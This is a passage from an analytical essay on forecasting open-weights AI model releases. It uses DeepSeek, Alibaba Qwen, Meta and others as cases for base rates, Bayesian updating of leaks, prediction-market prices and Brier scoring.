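| Sparse attention | V3.2-Exp note, September 2025 | Right |
| Runs on Chinese chips | V3.1 comment, August 2025; press, February and March 2026 | Right |
| mHC | Research paper | Right |
| Attention heads of size 512 | MODEL1 code, January | Right |
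| Million-token context | Rumours from February; website change in March | Right |
| About 1 trillion parameters, 32 to 37 billion active | Leaks, by March | Too low: 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active |
| Better than Claude and GPT at coding | Press, January | Partly right |
| Engram | Research paper | Wrong |
| Images and video | Press, March | Wrong: text only |

Some of the correct entries were easy guesses. By early 2026, a million-token window was a natural next step for a company that had spent a year learning to process long texts more efficiently. mHC and the size of the attention heads are better evidence that the signals were useful, because a head size of 512 would have been very hard to guess without the code.

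A buyer who used the leaked table to size a server would have ended up with one far too small. At V4-Pro's number of bytes per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters would take about 540 gigabytes, but V4-Pro takes 865.

Whether the coding claim holds depends on the type of coding. In DeepSeek's own results, V4-Pro scored 93.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, against 88.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. On tasks taken from the company's engineering work, it solved 67%, while the older Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70%. V4-Pro was therefore weaker as an agent for long programming jobs than the January report had suggested.

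Engram shows the risk of treating a published paper as a product plan. Kilo Code, a company that makes programming tools, sorted the V4 rumours in late February and marked Engram "TRUE" because DeepSeek had published the paper. Recode China AI also described references to Engram in the MODEL1 code. But V4 did not use Engram, and DeepSeek's technical report lists such modules among the directions the company wants to explore later. DeepSeek had published the mHC and Engram papers within weeks of each other, so a reader could not have told from their timing which one V4 would use.

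The rumour about images was partly right about DeepSeek's plans. DeepSeek said in its technical report that it was working on adding other kinds of input, and it released V4.1-Flash in September, six months after the Financial Times report. The model can read images, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, but that is a different ability from generating them.

The dates did much worse until the last three weeks:

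| Signal | Expected launch | Days until V4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, 9 January | Mid-February | 105 | About ten weeks too early |
| MODEL1 as read by Gülen, 21 January | Mid-February | 93 | About ten weeks too early |
| Financial Times, by 2 March | That week | 53 | About seven weeks too early |
| The Information, 3 April | "Likely in the next few weeks" | 21 | Right |
| Chinese media on Liang's plans, by 20 April | April | 4 or more | Right |
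| Post on X, 19 April | "Next week" | 5 | Right |

The two mid-February forecasts should not count as independent, because the MODEL1 code contained no launch date. Gülen's article linked the code to a launch around Lunar New Year, which the press had already predicted. A forecaster who read one article about the code and another about the January leak might have become more confident in a February launch, although only the leak had any information about timing.

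The signals in April were better supported. The Information again reported that a launch was coming, this time adding that Chinese technology companies were already preparing for it. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek V4 launch expected this week following researcher's tweet* (2026) described large advance orders by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for AI chips. It also repeated reports that Liang had told staff to expect the model in April.

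The post on X was the most accurate signal and one of the hardest to trust beforehand. Yifan Zhang, a Princeton researcher who had worked at ByteDance, wrote only "V4, next week." He did not name DeepSeek and had no stated connection to the company. After so many missed dates, a sceptical reader had good reason to ignore him. Around 10 April, the news agency AFP still found V4 "nowhere in sight" in *Waiting for DeepSeek*, a report carried by eNCA. Zhang's post was worth taking seriously mainly because it agreed with the reports about Liang's plan.

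The signals were a better guide to V4's design than to its launch date because a company settles a model's design long before launch. Code has to match that design for the model to run, so the size of an attention head in January was likely to be the same in April. A launch date depends on unfinished work. DeepSeek may have needed more training, more time to adapt V4 to Huawei's chips, or both, and even a well-informed source in January could not have known how long that would take. A leaked date can therefore accurately reflect the company's plan at the time and still be a bad forecast.

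The most useful signs of a release's timing appeared only when little work remained. Pages with the final model's name, anonymous public tests and the new modes on DeepSeek's website all came less than a month before a release. That is too late to help someone choosing a server in January, but early enough for someone who can postpone a contract by a few weeks.

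## Judging whether the weights will be published at all

Hints can show that a model is nearly finished, but its developer may still sell access and keep the weights. A forecast of downloadable weights therefore has two parts:

chance of weights by a deadline = chance of a launch by then × chance that the weights follow in time

If a forecaster thinks a model has an 80% chance of launching, and a 60% chance of having its weights published if it launches, the overall chance of published weights is 48%. The second probability is often harder to estimate because a launch announcement may not mention weights.

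### DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813

In August 2026 DeepSeek launched the final V4-Pro without saying whether it would publish the weights. Its notice (DeepSeek, 2026) covered the app, the website, the API, support for OpenAI's Codex programming tool and new prices. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, described the model as available "via API only". He could not confirm that DeepSeek planned to publish the weights, but he thought it likely because the company had published those of April's V4-Pro and July's V4-Flash update. He later added that the weights were on Hugging Face as an 893-gigabyte download.

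Forecasters can turn Willison's reasoning into a sibling rule: a developer that has published the weights of other recent models in a family will probably publish the weights of a new model in that family too. The rule makes sense because such a developer has already accepted the main drawbacks of openness, which are that rivals can study the model and other companies can host it for less. The case for V4-Pro was unusually strong because one of the siblings was an earlier version of the same model. Anyone had been able to host that version since April, so keeping the August weights private would have protected only the improvement between the two.

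### Alibaba's Max models

The sibling rule does badly on Alibaba, which calls its largest Qwen models Max. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the company had offered Max models only through its API and chat app since the line began in January 2025. It published the weights of many smaller Qwen models over the same period.

In the clearest example, from April 2026, Alibaba released the open-weights Qwen3.6-35B-A3B three days before Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, and Qwen3.6-27B soon afterwards, according to The AI Track's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, Its Most Powerful AI Model Yet* (2026). A forecaster using the sibling rule would have expected Alibaba to publish the Max model's weights too, but the company was releasing small models for people who wanted to run their own and reserving larger ones for paying customers.

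A same-tier rule handles this better. It bases the forecast on what the developer did with its last model of the same rank and ignores the smaller siblings. The table applies both rules to six launches and counts "no open siblings" as a forecast that the model will stay closed.

| Model | Open siblings at launch | Last model of the same tier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max, January 2025 | Yes | None | Closed |
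| Qwen3-Max, 2025 | Yes | Closed | Closed |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Closed | Closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | No | Closed | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | No | Closed | Weights after 9 days |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro 0813, August 2026 | Yes | Open | Weights followed |

The sibling rule is right in two cases out of six and the same-tier rule in four out of five. These counts overstate the difference, because the closed Max models probably reflect a single decision that Alibaba kept to. The same-tier rule's score also depends on how a forecaster defines a tier. The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours* names Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from February 2026, as Alibaba's last open flagship. If that model counts as the predecessor of Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, the same-tier rule fails in April too.

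Even the part of Alibaba's pattern that looked safest, releasing smaller models with open weights, did not hold for Qwen3.7. Codersera's *Qwen 3.7 Max* (2026) correctly expected Qwen3.7-Max to stay closed. It also expected smaller Qwen3.7 models with open weights in June or July, based on what Alibaba had done with Qwen3.6, though it noted that Alibaba had not confirmed this. Qwen's release log lists no Qwen3.7 weights between Qwen3.6 in April and Qwen3.8 in August.

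Neither rule would have predicted the release of Qwen3.8-Max's weights. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B came out two days after the Max weights, too late to serve as a hint. But when Alibaba launched the paid service on 3 August, it promised the weights for the following week. A developer's dated promise is better evidence than its past habits, and a forecaster who had given Qwen3.8-Max a 10% chance based on earlier Max models should have raised it sharply that day. An undated promise is weaker evidence, since Alibaba never kept the one it made for Qwen2.5-Max.

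### Companies that changed course

Meta broke its pattern twice in 2026. It had launched the open-weights Llama family in February 2023, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), and kept publishing weights through 2025. On 8 April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and an API, without releasing its weights for download. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, last revised November 2026) uses the launch as an example of a developer choosing to be less open.

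Meta changed direction again on 10 August. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, and promised those of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) said the promise covered "a version of" Muse Spark, which could mean a weaker model.

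Meta released the weights on 15 October, 66 days after promising them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the size as 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the model Meta had promised. By then it was no longer Meta's best model, since Meta had released the stronger Muse Wonder three days earlier, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026).

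Meta gave mixed signals before the August announcement. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* says that a Meta launch five days earlier had not mentioned open source, but Fortune notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had argued for open models in the Wall Street Journal in July. A chief executive's public argument for open weights is stronger evidence than a product page that doesn't mention them, because product pages often omit them even when a release is coming, as DeepSeek's did.

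When Mozilla wrote in September 2026 that "a major US lab returned to open weights" in the previous six weeks, it almost certainly meant Meta, which released Muse Glimmer in that period. OpenAI's return with gpt-oss was a year too early, and Amazon's Ergo came almost three months too late.

OpenAI returned to open weights by releasing gpt-oss as a separate product under the Apache 2.0 licence while keeping its main GPT models closed, whereas Meta opened a model it had first sold as a service. OpenAI may well publish an open-weights model, but that gives forecasters little reason to expect the weights of its next main GPT model.

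Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026. Two days later, Raschka's comparison ranked it first among American open-weights models, the position Meta had claimed for Muse Spark Open 47 days before. Few people forecasting from past releases would have expected the leading American open-weights model to come from Amazon. The timeline of key open-weights models in Lambert's lecture includes no Amazon models.

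If Muse Spark counts as Llama's successor, the same-tier rule has held in only four of seven cases, including Meta's two reversals. All three failures were changes of policy. The rule would hold much more often across a full list of releases, because companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu have published one model after another and routine cases attract less attention. A forecaster can therefore trust the rule most of the time but should rarely give a probability above 90% based on it alone, particularly if the company has new leaders, has lost ground to rivals or has just reorganised its research.

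### Government limits

A government could stop a release that the developer wants to make. In summer 2026, Washington debated a ban on open weights. On 24 July, a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations published a letter in favour of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026). The letter compares them with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet and that the US military also uses. NVIDIA has a commercial interest because it sells the chips on which people run downloaded models.

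The US government decided against the ban, according to Mozilla. Meta and Amazon have both published large models since September, which supports that account. The argument is unlikely to be over, though. Interconnects predicted that alarm at each new, stronger closed model would lead to renewed calls for a ban, as happened with Claude Mythos.

The same essay argues that a ban would not work. Training a model close to the frontier costs little compared with running one for millions of users, so if the US banned open models above a certain size, another country would eventually train and publish them. Americans would then use those models with less oversight. This is a good reason to doubt a ban would keep strong models out of people's hands, but it does not show that a ban is unlikely, because governments pass laws that are hard to enforce. A US ban would also affect some forecasts much more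 than others. It could end releases by Meta and Amazon while barely changing the expected date of the next Kimi model.

China had no general ban on publishing weights when its rules were reviewed in July 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, and mostly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights. Since that review, Chinese companies have published more very large models, most recently Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, which suggests they are still free to do so. These releases don't show whether officials have ever held up an individual model, because outsiders might notice only an unexplained delay.

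Other rules add work before a release but do not prevent it. For example, California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation, but a developer loses the exemption if it makes money from the model, according to *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025). A licence that charges large customers, like the one for Kimi K3, could therefore require more paperwork in Europe than a free one.

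Government limits matter most in forecasts about several companies at once. Suppose three American developers each have a 70% chance of publishing a large model next year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 97%. Now suppose that each 70% already allows for a 10% risk of a ban on all of them. Without a ban, each company's chance is 0.7/0.9, or 78%, and

chance of at least one release = 0.9 × (1 − 0.22³) = 89%

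The risk of no release at all rises from 3% to 11%, although no single company's chance has changed.

### What a company gains and loses by publishing

**Hosting income** is the most direct loss. A developer can charge for running a model whose weights are free, as Alibaba does with Qwen on its cloud service, but other companies can offer the same model for less. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that on OpenRouter, the cheapest outside host charged 27% of the developer's price in the median case, and outside hosts received most of the money spent on open-weights models. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of AI use but 4% of revenue.

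Publishing the weights need not reduce the developer's income immediately. With Kimi K3, most outside hosts matched Moonshot's price on the first day. Moonshot's licence also requires large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement. Such terms make publication more likely because they let the developer keep some of the income it would otherwise give up.

**Training costs** give a company a reason to charge for a model first. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates of $100 million to $1 billion for training a frontier model. VentureBeat's *Alibaba's proprietary Qwen3.7-Max can run for 35 hours autonomously* attributed Alibaba's closed release to training costs and said the company was following OpenAI and Google in selling its best models and giving away slightly weaker ones.

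But a developer has only a short time to earn that money back. In the OpenRouter data, the typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch phase and three quarters within 20. A developer therefore gives up much less revenue by publishing the weights a few months after launch than by publishing them on launch day. This fits Meta's decision to open Muse Spark 1.2 only once it had something better to offer.

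The fall in revenue share exaggerates how quickly an old model loses value to its developer. OpenRouter's total revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, and the median frontier model still on sale a year later brought in only about 8% less than at the start. OpenRouter's customers also switch models unusually easily. A developer whose customers are mostly large companies on long contracts has a stronger reason to wait before publishing the weights.

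**Strong rivals** reduce what a company loses by publishing its weights. A company whose model is second best can't charge much for it anyway, and publishing may win it users and influence. Chinese model families had taken a large share of downloads on Hugging Face while Llama stalled, and Futurum Group links Meta's return to open weights to this loss of position. In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that American open models should be the best in the world.

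Zhang and colleagues put a number on the pressure that open models exert. If every closed developer stopped improving its models, each would lose market share to the open alternative at the rate

θ × s₀ × g

Here θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability, s₀ is the open alternative's share of the market and g is the yearly growth of the frontier. Their estimates give 2.74 × 0.19 × 1.03, or about 0.53, so a closed developer would lose about 41% of its share in a year. They also calculate that s₀ would rise to 0.39 if the capability gap narrowed as it did in their data, which would raise the yearly loss to about 66%. These figures are rough because the measured s₀ also includes free services and many small models. Still, a developer protects less by keeping a model closed when it would lose more of that model's customers to open ones anyway.

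**Safety risk** makes developers less willing to publish weights, as OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss showed. Withholding a model achieves less when people can already download a similar one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites the argument, from earlier work, that an open model's risk should be judged against its substitutes. Safety is therefore a stronger reason to withhold a model that would set a new open record than one that only equals Kimi K3.1 Pro. Forecasters who predict a large jump in open capabilities should allow for the greater chance that a cautious developer will withhold the model that would produce it.

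Zhang and colleagues also treat competition between developers as a game. Each month, two equal companies decide whether to pay a fixed cost to release a model at the research frontier or let their existing model age. Releasing too often wastes money on small improvements, and waiting too long loses customers. If a release costs 0.4% to 0.8% of the market's yearly revenue, each company releases four to six models a year, one or two months after its rival. At 4% to 6%, each releases little more than one a year, five or six months after its rival. At 1% to 3%, the game has no stable pattern of this kind.

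In the game, two companies choose when to launch a model, but neither can choose to publish weights. An open-weights alternative exists from the start and takes some of the customers. The useful result for forecasters is that a rival's launch can lead a company to launch sooner, but whether it then publishes the weights is a separate decision.

Xu and colleagues model how open a developer chooses to be. The developer sets a fee and decides how much to share with a business customer, who learns to work with the model and may later switch to a rival. If the customer learns little that is specific to the model, the developer can't keep the customer, so it shares everything and charges a high fee while it can. If the customer learns more, keeping them becomes worthwhile, and the developer shares less because shared tools and information would also make switching easier. If the customer learns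 a great deal, they are likely to stay, so the developer can lower its fee and share more again.

Openness is therefore lowest in the middle, when customers are worth keeping but could still leave. This might help explain why a company like Alibaba would close its largest models and later open them again. But the paper does not test that, and outsiders can't easily measure how attached a company's customers are. The paper's model also assumes that the developer can charge a fee even when it shares everything, which fits Kimi K3's licence better than DeepSeek V4's MIT licence.

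## Turning past intervals and signals into a probability

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a release by counting the developer's past releases, turning the count into a rate, and adjusting the rate for current signals. The forecaster can then compare the estimate with a market price and score it once the outcome is known. For DeepSeek, the unadjusted rate gives a 44% chance of some new weights in a given month and a 12% chance of a new major version.

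### From a count to a base rate

Suppose a developer made n releases in T months, an average rate of n/T a month. Divide the next t months into k short slots. The chance of a release in any one slot is about nt/(Tk), so the chance that every slot stays empty is (1 − nt/(Tk))ᵏ. As the slots get shorter, this approaches e^(−nt/T), and therefore

chance of at least one release in t months = 1 − e^(−nt/T)

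The formula treats every moment as equally likely to bring a release, however long ago the last one was.

The release list of DeepSeek (2025) has seven dates in 2025 on which the company released a new general-purpose model with open weights: R1 on 20 January, an update to V3 on 25 March, an update to R1 on 28 May, V3.1 on 21 August, V3.1-Terminus on 22 September, V3.2-Exp on 29 September, and both V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale on 1 December. With n = 7, T = 12 and t = 1, the chance of at least one release in a month is 1 − e^(−0.58), or 44%.

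For a new major version, the only interval available before V4 was the 7.7 months or so between V2 in May 2024 and V3 in December. One release in 7.7 months gives 12%. Other ways of counting fall in between:

| What counts as a release | Past releases | Chance in one month |
|---|---|---|
| Any general-purpose weights | 7 in 12 months | 44% |
| The same without the experimental V3.2-Exp | 6 in 12 months | 39% |
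| R1, V3.1 and V3.2 only | 3 in 12 months | 22% |
| A new major version | 1 in 7.7 months | 12% |

The count has to match the question. The top row is for someone waiting for any better DeepSeek model, and the bottom row is for someone trading on "V5".

### Why the rate failed for V4

If V4 had taken as long as V3, it would have arrived in mid-August 2025. *DeepSeek V4 released by April 15?*, a page about a Polymarket question, uses the same method and gives a range of June to August 2025. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, 484 days after V3 and about eight months after the mid-August estimate.

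Part of the error came from having so little data. Even if one release every 7.7 months had been the true rate, the chance of waiting 484 days or longer would have been e^(−15.9/7.7), or 13%. But nobody can know a rate from one interval. A standard correction averages the formula over all the rates that could have produced the record, treating every order of magnitude as equally likely beforehand:

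chance of at least one release in t months = 1 − (T/(T + t))ⁿ

With this version, the chance of a wait as long as V4's rises to 7.7/(7.7 + 15.9), or 33%. The correction makes little difference when there are more releases. For the seven in 2025, it lowers the monthly chance only from 44% to 43%.

The assumption of a constant rate was itself a problem, because it gave V4 the same 12% chance of release in January 2025, a few days after V3, as in April 2026. A new generation takes months to design and train, so the true chance must have been close to zero at first and much higher later. Counting the time since V3 makes the forecast worse. By 1 April 2026 DeepSeek had released one major version in about 23 months, which gives a 4% chance for April, the month V4 arrived. A long wait can mean that the developer has slowed down or that the model is nearly ready, and the number of past releases isn't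 enough to tell which.

A rate based on past releases also can't account for a later change in how the developer works. Miller (2026), in *What Changes in AI Development Mean for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Market Position*, attributed V4's delay to a shift towards Chinese chips. Her article is weak evidence, since it is dated two days after V4 came out and still describes the model as upcoming. But a change of hardware is a plausible cause, and a forecaster couldn't have inferred it from the V2 and V3 release dates.

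After V3.2, DeepSeek published no general-purpose weights for 144 days. Even at the better-supported 2025 rate of seven releases a year, a gap that long had a 6% chance. Three of the six gaps between releases in 2025 had been 63 or 64 days, which looked like a schedule, but the next six lasted 144, 98, 13, 8, 20 and 37 days.

### Release intervals by developer

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, includes a table of 338 model releases from January 2025 to October 2026. It lists the month of each release and marks which models have open weights. The next table gives intervals for five developers, calculated from this data. The DeepSeek row counts release dates, and the other rows count successive main models.

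| Developer and models counted | Releases | Average interval | Shortest and longest | Chance in one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, R1 to V4.1-Flash | 12 | 1.8 months | 0 and 4 months | 42% |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 to K3 | 7 | 2.0 months | 1 and 3 months | 39% |
| Zhipu, GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.3 | 6 | 2.2 months | 2 and 3 months | 37% |
| MiniMax, Text-01 to M3 | 7 | 2.8 months | 1 and 5 months | 30% |
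| Alibaba, largest open Qwen models | 4 | 5.3 months | 3 and 7 months | 17% |

The Alibaba row covers Qwen3-235B, its July 2025 update, Qwen3.5-397B and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max. Counting every small Qwen model would give a much higher rate, but it would help little in predicting when Alibaba will next publish a very large one.

Monthly dates are accurate enough for these averages. The error in the time between the first and last release is less than a month, so an average over six intervals is off by at most about five days. Single intervals are much less certain, because releases in neighbouring months could be two days or almost two months apart.

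Kadam's table also dates each model by its first public release, which may be paid access and not the weights. A model's status can change too. The table lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 as closed, although Meta published its weights in October. A forecaster should check the dates of the last few releases on the developer's own pages.

Zhipu's releases are too regular for the constant-rate formula. Four of the five intervals between them were two months long, and the other was three. The formula gives a 37% chance of a new model within a month of the last one, but none of the intervals was that short. For a developer this regular, the share of past intervals that ended within a given time is a better guide.

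Relying only on past intervals can also make a forecaster too confident. None of Moonshot's intervals between K2 and K3 was longer than about three months, so a forecaster might have treated a longer wait as impossible. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro's weights 100 days after K3's. The constant rate more sensibly gave a wait that long a 19% chance.

The five developers' release rates can be added to forecast a release from any of them. Together they average 2.04 releases a month, so the chance that at least one publishes in a given month is 1 − e^(−2.04), or 87%. This assumes that they release independently. If they all hold back for the same reason, such as a holiday or a new law, a month with no releases becomes more likely.

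### When past releases stop being a guide

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that could make its past releases less useful for forecasting future ones. It requires separate approvals for offering a model on the company's hosted service and for releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026). DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model then available and with leading closed models. The company also restated its commitment to open weights.

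All of DeepSeek's releases in the table came before this policy. The title of TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) indicates that the conditions are aimed at its top models, so DeepSeek's past release rate is probably still a fair guide for small updates, but less so for a model that would set a new record for open models.

A forecaster can allow for the policy by multiplying the rate by the share of models they expect to pass. With an illustrative share of 80%, DeepSeek's 2025 rate falls from 0.58 to 0.47 a month and the monthly chance from 44% to 37%. A review that delays weights without blocking them needs a different adjustment, such as moving the start of the forecast window back by a few weeks.

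Governments may also change the rate of open-weights releases. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought the reaction overblown because the document provides for automatic approval of open-source technology, but noted that others see it as a framework China could later use to regulate its AI industry. For now the proposal justifies at most a small reduction in the rate forecast for Chinese developers. If it became law without the automatic approvals, forecasters would have to estimate that rate afresh from releases after that date.

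### Adjusting for a signal

Bayes' rule gives a consistent way to combine a base rate with new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the signal if the release is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if the release is not coming. A signal equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability of a release unchanged.

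For example, the first press report about V4's launch came on 9 January 2026, when The Information reported that DeepSeek would launch the model in mid-February. At one major version every 7.7 months, the base rate for a release by the end of February, 50 days after the report, is 19%, or odds of 0.24.

The forecaster now has to estimate how often such a report appears. Suppose it would appear 40% of the time before a real launch and 10% of the time otherwise. Both figures are invented, since nobody has a long enough record of leaks to measure them. The ratio is then 4, and

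odds after the report = 0.24 × 4 = 0.95, or a probability of 49%

CGTN and an article about the MODEL1 code soon repeated the February date. A forecaster who multiplied by 4 for each of the three reports would have got the following:

| Reports counted as independent | Odds | Probability of V4 by 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 79% |
| 3 | 15 | 94% |

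DeepSeek didn't release V4 in February. The leak deserved a large adjustment, but only once. After The Information had published its story, other sites were going to repeat it whether or not DeepSeek was on schedule, so each repetition had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The ratio for any new report has to take into account what the forecaster already knows:

ratio for the second report = chance of the second report, given the first and a launch ÷ chance of the second report, given the first and no launch

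A second report can still add evidence if it contains new information. In April, for example, CnTechPost reported large chip orders by Chinese companies preparing for V4. The same people might have supplied both this information and the expected date, so a ratio of 2 would be more cautious than another 4.

A missed date is also evidence about how reliable the leaks are. When February ended without V4, the chance of a February launch fell to zero, and forecasters should also have given the next leaked date a lower likelihood ratio. They often make only the first update, so each new rumour moves them as much as the last.

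A signal that comes late in a release can justify a larger ratio. Moonshot opened paid access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 but had not published the weights by the end of the month. On 31 October, a forecaster could have asked whether Moonshot would release new weights by 15 November. Moonshot had completed six intervals in the 476 days since K2, which gives a base rate of 17% for a release within 15 days.

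Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer has just opened paid access in 60% of the cases where weights arrive within two weeks, and in 6% of the cases where they don't. The ratio of 10 raises the odds from 0.21 to 2.1 and the probability to 68%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Because the example benefits from hindsight, it shows how to do the calculation but is not evidence that the method works.

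### What the markets expected

A market price gives a forecaster something to compare with the result. On Polymarket, a price of 17.5 cents for a "Yes" share implies a chance of about 17.5%. Three web pages that copied Polymarket's prices recorded these:

| V4 by | Price of "Yes" | Approximate date of the price | Traded by then | Base rate on that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2026 | 17.5% | 12 March | $1,500 | 3.8% |
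| 7 April 2026 | 3.2% | 4 April or earlier | $10,000 | 1.3% |
| 15 April 2026 | 61.5% | 1 April or earlier | $99,000 | 5.8% |

The base rates use the interval of 7.7 months and the days left until each deadline.

The date of the first price is fairly clear, because *DeepSeek V4 released by March 21?* gives nine days to expiry. The dates of the other two are less certain. *DeepSeek V4 released by April 7?* lists its settlement date as 4 April, and the page for 15 April lists 1 April. Neither market could have settled before its deadline while V4 was unreleased, so these dates are probably when the site last updated the pages.

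The commentary on those two pages doesn't help establish the dates. The page for 7 April mentions a "nearly 15-month window remaining", which would put the analysis in early 2025. A forecaster who wants to use such prices should save Polymarket's own price history at the time and record the hour.

The two April prices also look odd together. If they came from the same day, traders gave V4 a 3% chance of release by 7 April and a 58% chance of release in the next eight days. That is possible if traders expected a launch in one particular week, but the pages more likely recorded the prices on different days, as expectations changed.

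The sums traded were small, especially in March. The page for the 21 March question tracked three experienced traders with $933 between them, and they disagreed about the outcome. With so little money in the market, one person with a few hundred dollars can move the price noticeably. Trading eventually reached about $59,000 on the 21 March question and $271,000 on the 15 April one, but those later totals are not evidence that the early prices were well informed.

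Polymarket's *Next DeepSeek Pro released by...?*, which opened in August, was smaller still. Traders could bet on when a successor to V4-Pro's August version would be released. The page shows 50% for a release by 31 October, with $42 traded, and 61% for one by 30 November, with $217 traded. The text under the rules gives a pace of launches "every 60-70 days" that covers all DeepSeek models together. The only interval between V4-Pro versions was 111 days. With that interval, the formula gives 50% for the 78 days to the end of October and 62% for the 108 days to the end of November.

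The close match with the prices may be a coincidence. With $42 traded, 50% could be the market's opening price. The correction for small samples lowers the two forecasts to 41% and 49%. DeepSeek's list shows no newer Pro model up to its latest entry on 13 November, so the October question resolved "No" and the lower forecast was closer.

The play-money market on Manifold is harder to compare because its rule was looser. Traders bet on when V3's successor would appear, with a volume of about 14,000 units of play currency. When DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, one trader complained that the price for July–August had risen too far. That price now reflected both the chance that DeepSeek would release a new generation and the chance that V3.1 would count as one.

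Under a rule that accepted V3.1, the base rate would have looked very accurate, but only if the forecaster had used a stricter rule for past releases. V3.1 came out 238 days after V3, almost exactly as long as V3 had taken after V2. The rule that accepted V3.1 would also have counted V2.5, which DeepSeek released in September 2024, and this would have shortened the past interval to about four months.

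### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For several forecasts, the usual summary is the average. V4 missed all three deadlines, so each outcome is 0:

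| V4 by | Market score | Base-rate score |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| 7 April | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 15 April | 0.378 | 0.003 |
| Average | 0.137 | 0.002 |

The base rate scored much better because every outcome was "No", and the lowest forecast always scores best on such questions. Someone who said 0% each time would have scored a perfect 0 without knowing anything about DeepSeek.

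Adding one question with the opposite outcome reverses the ranking. On 1 April the base rate gave V4 a 12% chance of being released by the end of the month. V4 was released in that time, so the forecast scores 0.77 and raises the base rate's average to 0.195. The market would have had a better average over the four questions if its forecast for this one had been above about 39%. Traders gave a release by 15 April a 61.5% chance, and they should have given a release by 30 April at least as much, since any release by the earlier date also meets the later one. At 61.5%, the market's average would have been 0.140.

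The three market prices also provide much less evidence than three separate forecasts would, because they all depended on the date of a single release and one of them, the 61.5%, accounts for 92% of the market's total score. Even in a perfectly calibrated market, events priced at 61.5% fail to happen 38.5% of the time, so the miss doesn't show that the traders were overconfident.

The number of questions needed to detect a forecaster's error depends on the size of the error. Suppose a forecaster says 60% each time but the events happen 45% of the time. With n independent questions, the observed share typically varies by √(0.6 × 0.4/n) by chance. It takes about 43 questions for the 15-point error to be twice that variation, which is the usual threshold for taking an error seriously. No single developer releases enough major versions to supply that many questions, so a forecaster has to combine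 questions about many companies.

Asking the same question at regular intervals prevents anyone from choosing only the memorable cases. For example, at the start of every month in 2026, a forecaster could have given a 44% chance that DeepSeek would release new general-purpose weights that month. DeepSeek did so in five of the ten months from January to October, based on Kadam's months plus the V4.1-Flash update, which DeepSeek's own list dates to 17 October.

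The forecast was therefore close to the right frequency, but its average Brier score was 0.253, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. A constant forecast can match the average without indicating which months will bring a release. The releases came in April and then in every month from July to October, so any skill had to come from signals. If evidence had led the forecaster to say 80% for April, that month's score would have fallen from 0.31 to 0.04.

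The forecaster should record both the base rate and the adjusted probability so that their accuracy can be compared later, along with the date, the deadline and the likelihood ratio used for each signal. If the adjusted forecasts don't score better than the base rates over a few dozen questions, the ratios were too large or the signals had little to do with timing.
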